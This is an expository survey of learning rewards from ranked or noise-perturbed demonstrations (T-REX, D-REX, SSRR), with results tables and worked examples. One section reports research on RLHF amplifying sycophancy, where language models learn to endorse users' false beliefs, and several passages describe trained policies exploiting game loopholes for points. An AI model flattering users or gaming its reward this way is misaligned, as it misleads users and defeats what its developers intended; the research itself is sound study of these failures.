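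A boundary through the origin cuts the space of weights in half, so the first comparison eliminates about half of the wrong rewards. With some simplifying assumptions, the second eliminates half of those left, and so on.

"Random" here means listing every pair of trajectories that could occur in the environment, ranking each pair by the true reward, and drawing from that list with equal probability. Doing this would require already having the true reward, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it is infeasible in practice.

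Repeated halving also requires all wrong rewards to be about equally easy to eliminate, which isn't true with only two features. A reward whose weights point in almost the same direction as the true weights ranks very few pairs differently, so it tends to survive. If the differences between trajectories point in all directions equally often, a reward at an angle φ from the true one survives each comparison with probability 1 − φ/180°. Averaged over all angles, 1/(k + 1) of the rewards survive k comparisons, so seven comparisons leave 1/8 of them instead of 1/128. With many features, most wrong rewards are roughly at right angles to the true one, so 1/2^k is a better approximation for the first few comparisons.

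Actual demonstrations give less information than random pairs. Twelve ranked trajectories make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, but when the reward is linear in its features, the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply all the others. If the third trajectory beats the second and the second beats the first, adding the two inequalities shows that the third beats the first. If one player produced all twelve, the trajectories may differ in the same few respects, in which case many of the boundaries that the comparisons set on the reward weights will nearly coincide.

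### The pairwise loss

Real judges contradict themselves, and strict constraints might then leave no reward at all. T-REX uses probabilities instead. Write R(τ) for the sum of the fitted rewards along a trajectory. The model of the judge is:

P(judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = exp(R(τ₁)) / (exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model (1952), which has the same form as the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1. But it describes how a judge chooses between trajectories, not how the demonstrator chooses actions, so the demonstrator can be arbitrarily bad.

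Training adjusts the reward to make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising:

loss = −Σ ln P(judge prefers the better trajectory to the worse one)

where the sum runs over all ranked pairs. If the fitted reward makes two trajectories tie, the probability is 0.5 and the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. If the better trajectory is ahead by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the pair adds only 0.13. If it is behind by 2, the pair adds 2.13. A constant reward therefore costs 0.69 for every pair of equal length, and training can improve on it by giving higher rewards to whatever is more common in the better trajectories.

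Once the fitted reward ranks every pair correctly, doubling the reward lowers the loss further. The size of a predicted gain is therefore as arbitrary as it was under the Boltzmann model.

A judge can also grade trajectories one at a time. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) fits a reward to ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", which it treats as ordered but with no fixed distance between grades. On simulated robot tasks, the method matched or outperformed existing methods based on ratings or pairs. Grading may be less work for the judge, but the fitted reward depends just as much on the judge's opinion.

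### How T-REX works

For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues followed these steps:

1. They took 12 recorded games and ranked them from worst to best.
2. They repeatedly picked two recordings at random, cut a snippet of equal length from each (50 to 100 observations), and labelled the snippet from the better game as the better one. This gave 6,000 pairs.
3. They trained a neural network to assign a reward to each observation, a stack of four screen images, by minimising the pairwise loss over the snippets.
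4. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a policy on the network's reward for 50 million frames.

Cutting games into snippets turns a short list of rankings into a large training set, but some of the labels are false because part of a bad game can be better than part of a good one. In each training pair, the snippet from the better game never started earlier than the one from the worse game. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than choosing both starting points freely, probably in part because it encourages rewards that rise as a game progresses. It is reasonable to assume that rewards rise this way in Atari games, but that assumption doesn't come from the rankings.

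The researchers hid the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't read them off the screen. In Enduro, a racing game, policies trained on short snippets scored no points, so the researchers used whole games with most of the frames removed.

The demonstrator was a reinforcement learning program at successive stages of its training. The learner received only the order of the games. The main experiments took that order from the true score, so they test what a learner can do when the ranking is always right.

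### Results on Atari games

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and scored more than twice as high in four of them. The last two columns of the table come from a second experiment, in which crowdworkers ranked the same recordings.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true score | T-REX, ranked by crowdworkers | Pairs the crowdworkers got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
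| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

Each T-REX score is an average over 30 games from the best of three training runs. Picking the best run requires the true score, which someone using IRL in practice wouldn't have. The table therefore shows that the method can beat its demonstrations by a wide margin, but not how often a user should expect it to.

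A high score also doesn't prove that the fitted reward was accurate. Brown and colleagues checked this separately by comparing fitted and true returns on other playthroughs, including some far better than any demonstration. The two agreed well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the fitted reward extrapolated beyond the data. The network gave its highest reward to a screen with all the aliens gone and the player's barriers intact, although no demonstration had cleared the aliens.

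Agreement was weaker in the other three games. In Pong, the fitted reward was higher for long games without a decisive win or loss. Each side in Pong tries to reach 21 points first, and the best demonstration lost by six. A 21–15 loss lasts longer than a 21–0 loss, so better losing games tend to be longer. Among wins the pattern reverses, because a 21–0 win is short. Brown and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, and a ranking that contains only defeats provides little evidence that winning is better than prolonging the game. The policy's average score of −2 counts as beating the demonstrator, although it is still a loss.

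In Q*bert, the policy learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board. No demonstration contained this trick, and the fitted reward poorly predicted the scores of better games. The policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration, but this is little evidence that the ranking taught the network what makes a good game.

T-REX scored zero in Hero even though the demonstrations were ranked perfectly. Hero involves finding a way through a maze while destroying walls and enemies and rescuing people, and Brown and colleagues suspect that this was too complex for the reward to extrapolate well. T-REX also failed in some games when it learned from recordings of novice human players. It beat the best of 12 human games in Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). But in Montezuma's Revenge it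 scored 0 against 2,600, and in Ms Pacman its 551 was below even the average human game of 818. Both are maze games with several objectives. The rankings again came from the true scores, so they were still perfect even though the demonstrators were people.

### Rankings with mistakes in them

Brown and colleagues tested how ranking errors affect T-REX by randomly swapping neighbouring trajectories in ranked demonstrations from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. T-REX still worked with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. This is a fairly easy test because each swap misorders two trajectories of similar quality and the errors have no consistent direction.

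The crowdworkers' mistakes were more natural. They watched two recordings side by side, with a short description of the game's goal, and chose the better performance or answered "Not Sure". Brown and colleagues collected six answers for each pair and used the most common one, dropping pairs where the vote was tied or "Not Sure" won. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

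The percentage of correct pairs was a poor guide to the outcome. In Beam Rider, with 63% correct, the policy did slightly better than with a perfect ranking. In Pong, with 80% correct, it fell from −2 to −13. Some of this could be luck, since the scores again come from the best of three runs. But it also matters which pairs the judges get wrong, and a single percentage doesn't capture that. (Brown and colleagues give the range of accuracy as 63% to 88%, which leaves out the 58.6% for Enduro in their own detailed results. In Enduro the labels were not much better than coin tosses, and the policy barely scored.)

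They also tried ranking demonstrations by date, assuming that a learner's later attempts are better than its earlier ones. The table shows how far three simulated robots travelled. HalfCheetah runs on two legs and Ant on four. The weakest demonstrations come from the earliest stages of training.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | Ranked by true score | Ranked by date | Trained on the true reward |
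|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, weakest | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, weakest | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Ant, weakest | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant, stronger | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

Ranking demonstrations by date worked about as well as ranking them by score in most cases, but the demonstrator was an algorithm that trained on the true reward, so its later demonstrations were usually better. People can also get worse over time. If the commuter used to drive A, switched to B during roadworks and never switched back, ranking those trips by date would put B above A.

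The robot experiments also show how narrow extrapolation can be. In the weakest HalfCheetah demonstrations the robot crawled, and the policy that T-REX learned from them crawled faster. It travelled almost four times as far as the best demonstration, but less than a quarter as far as a policy trained on the true reward. With the stronger Ant demonstrations, the fitted reward correlated less well with the true one, and the policy travelled about an eighth as far as the best demonstration.

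### Judges who share a bias

T-REX requires the judge, rather than the demonstrator, to be right, at least on average. The Bradley–Terry model treats the judge's errors as random, just as the Boltzmann model treats the demonstrator's errors. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore also applies to the judge. A judge who always picks the better trajectory under one reward gives the same rankings as a judge who always picks the worse trajectory under the negated reward. The rankings rule out the negated reward only if we assume that the judge ranks trajectories with more reward higher.

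That assumption is usually safe, but a milder bias can still mislead the learner. Developers of language models use the same loss in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards responses with a high reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, examine what happens when these people like agreement too much. By sycophancy they mean endorsing a false belief the user has expressed.

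Only some comparisons can create this problem. If both responses agree with the user, or both correct the user, the judge's choice doesn't favour agreement over correction. The relevant pairs have one response of each kind. Let P be the probability that judges prefer the agreeing response in such a pair. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the judges' choices exactly, the average reward for agreement exceeds the average reward for correction by:

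gap = the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over the mixed pairs

Suppose P is 60% for every mixed pair, so the judges only slightly prefer agreement. The gap is then ln 1.5, or 0.41. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies each response's original probability by exp(s × reward), where s is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the model originally agreed half of the time, and responses differ only in whether they agree, it will agree 60% of the time at s = 1, 88% at s = 5 and 98% at s = 10.

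Preferring agreement in most pairs isn't enough to produce a positive gap, because the average is over log-odds. If P is 60% in nine pairs and 1% in the tenth, the tenth pair's negative log-odds outweigh the other nine combined.

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used existing reward models to score responses to questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Each question had 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. They then generated several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made sycophancy more common on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less common on the others.

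In these cases the optimiser's predicted gain can be positive while the true gain is negative. Judges may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses, just large enough to prevent training from increasing sycophancy. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.41. But applying it requires detecting agreement reliably and knowing which of the users' beliefs are false, and the comparisons don't provide either piece of information.

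### Trusting some comparisons less than others

Another response is to give less weight to comparisons that look biased. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the inverse temperature back into the pairwise model and let it vary:

P(judge prefers response 1 to response 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r₁ − r₂)))

A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a judge's choice. The β for that comparison falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as D rises past a threshold. When β is near 0, the choice is treated as almost random, so it has little effect on the reward.

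They tested this on questions that tend to trigger known biases, such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. Each question had one sound answer and one biased one. The training labels were simulated and favoured the biased answer three times as often as the sound one. A model trained with the adjusted β gave the sound answer to 67.6% of the test questions, compared with about 2% when β was fixed at 1 and 42.4% before this training.

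Other fixed values of β did no better. When the labels favor the biased answer three to one, the best-fitting reward puts that answer ahead by (ln 3)/β, so changing β alters the size of the lead but not its sign. If β can differ between labels, the sound answer comes out ahead when its labels have a β more than three times that of the biased labels. With varying β, the method can therefore overrule a majority of the judges, which the voting and averaging methods for several demonstrators couldn't do.

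It can do this only because the language model recognises the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the model detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of sound answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most one point. For some types, the model's estimates were systematically in the wrong direction, and Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each type to find and reverse these. The comparisons therefore depend on a second judge, the language model, which the researchers had to correct with answers they already knew. Such correction is possible for errors of logic and probability, where textbooks agree on the right answer, but it is much harder if the judges' bias concerns what makes a commute pleasant.

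### Judgement written into rules

A judge can also give reasons. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attach a short written critique to every recorded action. The critique covers the current stage of the task, whether the action was good or bad, and often how to move instead. If a robot is inserting a peg, for example, the critique might say that the peg is out of line with the hole and should be tilted upwards.

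A program generates these critiques from rules that designers write for each task. The rules use measurements such as the distance to an object or whether the gripper is open, and the program turns the results into sentences. Like a ranking, the rules supply a judgement about quality that the behaviour itself doesn't contain. In a task where a robot arm puts a lid on a box, cloning succeeded 54.8% of the time, and adding the critiques raised this to 80.4%. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the critiques so that they no longer matched the actions, the success rate fell to 55.6%.

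The method, however, uses the judgement only to help the learner copy the expert, and gives it no reason to do better. The method has a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger set of mixed quality. A language model first learns from both sets to predict the critique of any action. The policy then incurs a penalty whenever its action makes the expert's critique less likely than the expert's action does, and the penalty disappears once the two match. The paper's theorem bounds the absolute difference between the policy's return and the expert's, so it limits improvement as well as loss, as Abbeel and Ng's bound does.

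In one experiment, the rules came closer to acting as a ranker. Yang and colleagues removed the separate expert set and treated any unbroken run of actions rated good by the rules as expert data. On the lid task, when they required ten good actions in a row, 87% of the selected data came from the expert and the learner succeeded 94% of the time. When they required only two, the figures were 33% and 71%. The learner could improve on the mixed demonstrations as a whole because the rules had picked out the better parts.

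They also had o4-mini, a general-purpose AI model, write the critiques from images and measurements. Its critiques matched the designers' rules on whether an action was good or bad only 46% of the time, and on how to move instead only 19% of the time. With these critiques, the learner put the lid on the box in 55.2% of attempts, about as often as with the shuffled critiques.

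## Making rankings by adding noise to a copied policy

Ranking demonstrations normally requires someone to judge them, and most logs don't include those judgements. In 2019, Brown and colleagues proposed a method that generates rankings automatically. A learner copies the demonstrator, makes the copy act at random some of the time, and assumes that more randomness means worse behaviour. They called the method Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX) and described it as the first to do much better than its demonstrations without rewards, human preferences or other extra information.

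D-REX replaces the optimality assumption with a much weaker one, that the demonstrator does better than someone who picks actions at random. This still excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner, because a commuter trying to have the worst possible commute would do worse than chance.

### How D-REX works

The method has five steps:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator by behavioural cloning.
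2. Run the copy at several noise levels. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise follows its own choice.
3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more.
4. Fit a reward to these rankings with the pairwise loss from T-REX.
5. Optimise the fitted reward with reinforcement learning.

For Atari games, Brown and colleagues used five noise levels between 0.02 and 1, with 20 runs at each, and made 40,000 pairs of snippets from the runs. They avoided a noise level of zero because a copy that never varies often gets stuck. In Breakout, for example, it may lose the ball and never press the button that releases a new one.

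The paper also uses a few recorded runs of each game in which the player did nothing, and ranks these last. Without them, the fitted reward often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and some policies collected it by staying on the start screen. Ranking inactivity last is a human judgement about the task, though a fairly safe one for video games. The paper acknowledges that this adds some domain knowledge, and that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky situations.

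### When noise adds mistakes

The rankings are right only if noise makes the copy worse. Brown and colleagues argue that it does by counting mistakes. Let β be the probability that the copy picks the best action in a state (this is not the inverse temperature from the Boltzmann model). Let |A| be the number of available actions, of which only one is best. The probability of a mistake at noise level ε is then:

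p(ε) = (1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε · (|A| − 1)/|A|

The first term covers the copy's own mistakes and the second covers random actions that turn out to be wrong. Collecting the terms in ε gives:

p(ε) = (1 − β) + ε · (β − 1/|A|)

Noise therefore adds mistakes only if β is above 1/|A|, the success rate of choosing actions at random. With four actions and β = 0.7, the mistake rate rises from 30% without noise to 75% at ε = 1. With β = 0.1, it falls from 90% to 75%, and if all mistakes are equally bad, every ranking is reversed. The paper assumes that |A| is large, which simplifies the formula to 1 − β(1 − ε). This removes the condition, so noise seems to harm any copy with β above zero.

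The derivation also assumes that β is the same in every state. Suppose a journey has 20 junctions with three exits each. The commuter always takes the best exit at 18 of them and always takes the same wrong exit at each of the other two. β averages 0.9, and full noise raises the number of wrong exits from 2 to about 13, so the rankings are correct. But β is 0 at the two bad junctions, where the best exit appears only in noisy journeys, which D-REX ranks low. If the reward function has a separate value for each exit, fitting it to these rankings will give the commuter's usual exit the highest value at all 20 junctions, and the learner will repeat both mistakes.

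Shared features can help. The commuter who always drives B has three routes that take 11, 15 and 27 minutes. A random choice among them takes 17.7 minutes on average, so noise makes the trips longer. If time is the only feature, the fitted reward penalises longer trips and the learner correctly chooses A. (It does so even though β is 0, since the commuter never takes the best route. The formula counts mistakes, but the ranking depends on what they cost, and driving C costs a lot.)

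If C took 16 minutes instead of 27, a random choice would average 14 minutes, so adding noise would shorten the trips. D-REX would still rank the noisier trips last, so it would learn a reward that favors longer trips and send the commuter down C.

Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. Brown and colleagues allow for this with a bound that grows as T²(1 − β(1 − ε)), where T is the number of steps. But this is an upper limit on the harm from mistakes, so its growth doesn't prove that the harm grows. Their measurements are better evidence, since the copy's average score fell almost steadily as they added noise in two simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games.

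### A habit mistaken for a goal

Correct rankings can still produce the wrong reward. Suppose a demonstrator has a habit of honking, so that the copy makes progress on 0.9 of steps and honks needlessly on 0.6. Random actions make progress on 0.4 of steps and honk on 0.3. The true reward is progress minus honking. If what happens at one step doesn't affect the next, noise mixes the two behaviours in proportion:

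- progress = 0.9 − 0.5ε
- honking = 0.6 − 0.3ε
- true reward = 0.3 − 0.2ε

The true reward falls steadily from 0.3 to 0.1, so D-REX ranks every pair of noise levels correctly.

Suppose we fit a reward with one weight for progress and one for honking. Between any two noise levels, the less noisy behaviour has more progress and more honking, and these differences are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.3. If training starts with both weights at zero, every step on the pairwise loss moves them in the direction (0.5, 0.3). The fitted reward is then a multiple of 0.5 × progress + 0.3 × honking, which rewards the learner for honking.

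| Behaviour | Progress | Honking | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy without noise | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| Half noise | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Random actions | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Always progress, always honk | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Always progress, never honk | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

If both rates can reach 1, the optimised policy makes progress and honks at every step. Its predicted gain over the copy is 0.17, but its true gain is −0.3. The best policy, which never honks, has a lower fitted reward than the copy.

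The true weights, 1 and −1, also put every pair in the right order, so the rankings can't rule out either reward. More noise levels or runs don't help, because the average differences all point in the same direction. Random comparisons between trajectories would narrow the choice much faster. In a real game, the effects of noise build up over time and the differences vary more, but they still reflect one demonstrator's habits and one way of disrupting them.

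Brown and colleagues explain the intuition behind D-REX this way: a feature is probably good if it is more common in noise-free runs, probably bad if it is more common in noisy runs, and probably unimportant if it is equally common at every noise level. Honking breaks the first rule because the demonstrator does it out of habit. If the demonstrator honked on 30% of steps, the same rate as random actions, the third rule would fail and honking would get a weight of zero.

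A single outside judgement is enough to correct the sign. Suppose someone who knows what the driver wants prefers a drive with progress of 0.8 and honking of 0.1 to the copy's 0.9 and 0.6. Writing w_p and w_h for the two weights, the rankings and the judgement require:

- from the noise rankings: 0.5·w_p + 0.3·w_h > 0
- from the judgement: −0.1·w_p − 0.5·w_h > 0

Both can hold only if w_p is positive. If w_p is set to 1, w_h must lie between −1.67 and −0.2, so every reward that fits now penalises honking. The optimised policy makes progress at every step without honking, and its true reward is 1.

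The judgement needs enough weight in training. If it were one pair among 40,000, it would barely affect the loss, and training might stop before the sign changed.

### Results on robots and Atari games

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. For the last column of the table, Brown and colleagues ignored the demonstrations and trained a separate policy on a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive.

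| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Cloning | D-REX | Reward for staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | −116 | 973 | – |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
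| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration by 77% on Hopper and 418% on HalfCheetah. The paper reports an average gain of 39% on the Atari games other than Q*bert. That average includes −168% for Pong, where a percentage means little because scores can be negative. D-REX's worst run also beat the demonstrator's worst in six of the seven games.

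In Pong, the demonstrator usually won and the D-REX policy usually lost. The D-REX policy did worse than both the copied policy it started from and a policy trained only to stay alive. In Q*bert, the D-REX policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The policy trained only to stay alive also scored high, at 17,074, so a high score in this game is little evidence that a reward captures what the demonstrator was trying to do.

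A policy trained with a reward for staying alive beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, although that reward contains nothing learned from the demonstrator. The clearest evidence for D-REX therefore comes from Enduro and Seaquest. A player can survive indefinitely in both games by doing nothing, and the policy trained to stay alive scored almost nothing.

Brown and colleagues didn't report this test for the robots, where it would have been useful. Hopper normally ends a run when the robot falls over. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) point out in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that the true return is then almost proportional to the length of the run, so any positive constant would look like an excellent reward. This may also explain why GAIL, whose reward is often positive at every step, beat D-REX on Hopper with a score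 of 2,700.

Another limit is that, as with T-REX, each score in the table is the best of three training runs, selected by the true score. The Hopper runs also varied so much (a standard deviation of 1,574) that some probably did worse than the demonstrations.

Brown and colleagues used reinforcement learning agents as demonstrators and stopped their training partway, when the agents were clearly better than random play but far from their eventual level. The agents had been learning from the true reward, which tends to remove habits that lower it, like needless honking, so the experiments probably contained few of the habits that would mislead D-REX. A person who has driven the same way for twenty years would be a harder test, because their driving could contain more of these habits.

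### Fitted rewards outside the training data

Huo, Wang and Xu (2023) reran D-REX with their own partly trained demonstrators in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, and reported averages over nine trials instead of the best of three. D-REX scored −20.6 on Pong, about the same as random play, but it still beat the cloned policy on ten of the twelve tasks.

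They also measured the correlation between the returns under D-REX's fitted reward and the true returns on five simulated robots. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative correlation means the fitted reward tends to rank worse behaviour higher.

| Robot | Correlation on noise-made runs | Correlation on unseen, better runs | Cloning score | D-REX score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.900 | 0.791 | 393 | 908 |
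| Hopper | 0.987 | −0.909 | 973 | 1,541 |
| Walker2d | 0.944 | −0.069 | 233 | 1,494 |
| Ant | 0.950 | 0.952 | 697 | 395 |
| Humanoid | 0.449 | 0.877 | 201 | 437 |

On Hopper, the fitted reward agreed almost perfectly with the true reward on the runs that D-REX had generated, but was almost exactly wrong on better runs. The resulting policy still beat the copy. On Ant, the fitted reward agreed best with the true reward on better runs, but the policy did worse than the copy. A correlation measured on another agent's runs can mislead in either direction because those runs don't cover all the behaviour that an optimiser will try. A user without the true reward couldn't calculate these correlations, and could check only that the fitted reward agreed with the rankings made by adding noise.

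Huo and colleagues proposed changing the pairwise loss to account for the size of the noise gap. They divide the difference between two runs' fitted returns by √(ln ε₁ − ln ε₂), where ε₁ is the higher noise level. The divisor is about 1.72 for noise levels of 0.95 and 0.05, and 0.83 for 0.5 and 0.25, so the first pair needs about twice the difference in fitted return to reach the same loss.

Their version scored higher than D-REX on 11 of the 12 tasks. On Hopper it averaged 2,809, although its correlation on better runs was still negative, at −0.624. On Ant it also did worse than cloning.

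### Fitting a curve to the noise

Chen and colleagues had already objected in 2020 that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. They consider three runs with increasing noise and fitted returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. With r₁ and r₃ held fixed, the part of the pairwise loss that depends on r₂ is:

ln(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) + ln(1 + exp(r₃ − r₂))

This is smallest when r₂ is halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100% would therefore give the same fitted returns as 0%, 1% and 100%, even though a run with 1% noise is probably almost as good as one with none.

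The problem is somewhat smaller than the theorem implies, because the theorem lets the three returns vary freely. In practice one network calculates all of them from the states each run visits. A run with 1% noise visits nearly the same states as a run without noise, so the network could hardly give it a return halfway between those of the noiseless run and random behaviour.

To find the actual relationship, Chen and colleagues added noise to fully trained policies in five Atari games and five robot tasks. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, but the position and steepness of the curve varied from task to task:

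performance(ε) = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀

This curve explained 99.6% of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2% for the relationship they attribute to D-REX. Their own method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), fits such a curve for each task:

1. Run adversarial IRL on the demonstrations to get a starting reward and a policy.
2. Run this policy at many noise levels and score each run with the starting reward.
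3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the scores.
4. Train a new reward so that the total for each run matches the height of the curve at its noise level.
5. Optimise the new reward.

Step 2 uses the starting reward in place of the true return, which isn't available. But adversarial IRL, like GAIL, fits that reward to the flawed demonstrations, so the reward tends to favour whatever the demonstrator does.

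The same argument applies to the honking example, although its curve is a straight line. If we could score the runs correctly, the curve would be 0.3 − 0.2ε, and only weights of 1 for progress and −1 for honking would reproduce both its height and its slope. This is an advantage over D-REX, whose rankings fit many different weights. But if the starting reward gives +1 for progress and +1 for honking, the curve is 1.5 − 0.8ε and only weights of 1 and 1 reproduce it, so SSRR returns the reward it started with.

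Fitting a smooth curve can filter erratic errors out of the starting reward, as Chen and colleagues describe. It can't remove an error that changes smoothly with noise, such as the reward for honking.

### What SSRR achieved

An adversarial reward is often unreliable on behaviour unlike the current policy's. Chen and colleagues therefore also introduce Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise to the policy during adversarial training so that the reward is trained on a wider range of behaviour. The table gives the correlation between fitted and true returns for each method, depending on which policy produced the noisy runs.

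| Robot | D-REX, cloned policy | SSRR, cloned policy | D-REX, adversarial IRL | SSRR, adversarial IRL | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.895 | 0.917 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.335 | 0.615 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

On Hopper, the source of the runs mattered far more than the method. D-REX and SSRR both failed with runs from a cloned policy but did well with runs from Noisy-AIRL. On Ant, SSRR did very well with runs that were almost useless for D-REX.

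Policies trained on SSRR's rewards scored 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant, compared with 1,085, 1,253 and 1,202 for the best demonstrations. The demonstrators were again partly trained agents. For each task, the researchers made five attempts at learning a reward and chose the one that correlated best with the true reward. This selection requires access to the true reward, as do D-REX's best-of-three scores.

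The paper's abstract and introduction don't fully match its tables:

- The abstract gives a correlation of about 0.75 for earlier work. That average uses 0.797 for D-REX on Hopper, which comes from runs by an adversarial IRL policy. With cloning, as in the original D-REX, the Hopper figure is −0.023 and the average is 0.48.
- The introduction gives SSRR's gain over the average demonstration on Ant as 141%, but the scores imply 241%. It also swaps D-REX's gains on Hopper (39%) and Ant (89%).
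- The abstract reports 40% more topspin in a table tennis experiment. The measurements show 14% more downward acceleration, which is the paper's measure of spin. The higher figure may exclude the part due to gravity, but the paper doesn't explain it.

In that experiment, Chen and colleagues guided a real robot arm through five deliberately mediocre topspin strokes. Random joint speeds were impractical on the arm, so they added smoother disturbances at nine levels, and the strokes became visibly worse. The learned stroke succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for adversarial IRL alone. Counting only successful strokes, it returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations.

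### Other ways to make behaviour worse

Random noise produces only certain kinds of bad behaviour. A follow-up paper, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), points out that a simulated cheetah acting at random stays roughly where it is, whereas one that runs backwards does worse. Noise alone is unlikely to produce a backward run. The effect of noise also depends on timing, because a random action matters much more in the middle of a manoeuvre than while the robot is idle.

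They tried to degrade the policy more systematically by training several versions of it with increasing handicaps. One series had fewer demonstrations (ten, six, three and one), another had smaller networks, and the third had a growing penalty on the size of the network's weights. The rest of the method was the same as SSRR.

| Handicap | HalfCheetah: correlation | HalfCheetah: policy score | Ant: correlation | Ant: policy score |
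|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Penalty on weights | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| Best demonstration | – | 1,246 | – | 1,559 |

The weight penalty produced a HalfCheetah policy that scored more than six times as high as the best demonstration. With fewer demonstrations, the correlation was only slightly lower, but the policy got less than half the best demonstration's score. On Ant, all three versions scored below the demonstrations' average of 1,298.

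Increasing a handicap doesn't always make behaviour worse. Chen and colleagues found that policies trained with a penalty of 1 or 100 performed well, while those with a penalty of 10 acted at random. The method still ranked the policies with a penalty of 100 as the worst. The researchers conclude that no single way of degrading behaviour is likely to suit every task, and a user without the true reward would struggle to tell which one to choose.

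### Harder tasks and limited demonstrators

More recent work has tested noise-made rankings on tasks where they are less likely to be right. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of two boats. People demonstrated the game by choosing manoeuvres such as "attack" or "guard". A policy trained to copy these choices won 99 of 100 games against a standard opponent, while one trained to copy the boats' individual steering movements won only two.

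They then replaced some of the copy's manoeuvres with random ones and fitted rewards to the resulting games. D-REX's reward was erratic and didn't clearly change when either team gained or lost ground. Part of the problem is that D-REX, like T-REX, doesn't let the snippet from the better run start earlier than the snippet from the worse one. If two noisy games both end in defeat, D-REX can pair the end of the less noisy game, when the team is already losing, with the start of the noisier one, when the score is still level. It then labels the losing position as better.

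The new method compares whole games and discards any pair whose noise-based ranking contradicts the score or result. It also requires the reward at the end of a won game to be higher than at the start of either game in the pair, and the reward at the end of a lost game to be lower. The resulting reward followed the score much more closely than D-REX's did, including in games that went better than any in the training data. But this improvement depends on knowing the score, which is the kind of outside judgement that adding noise was meant to replace.

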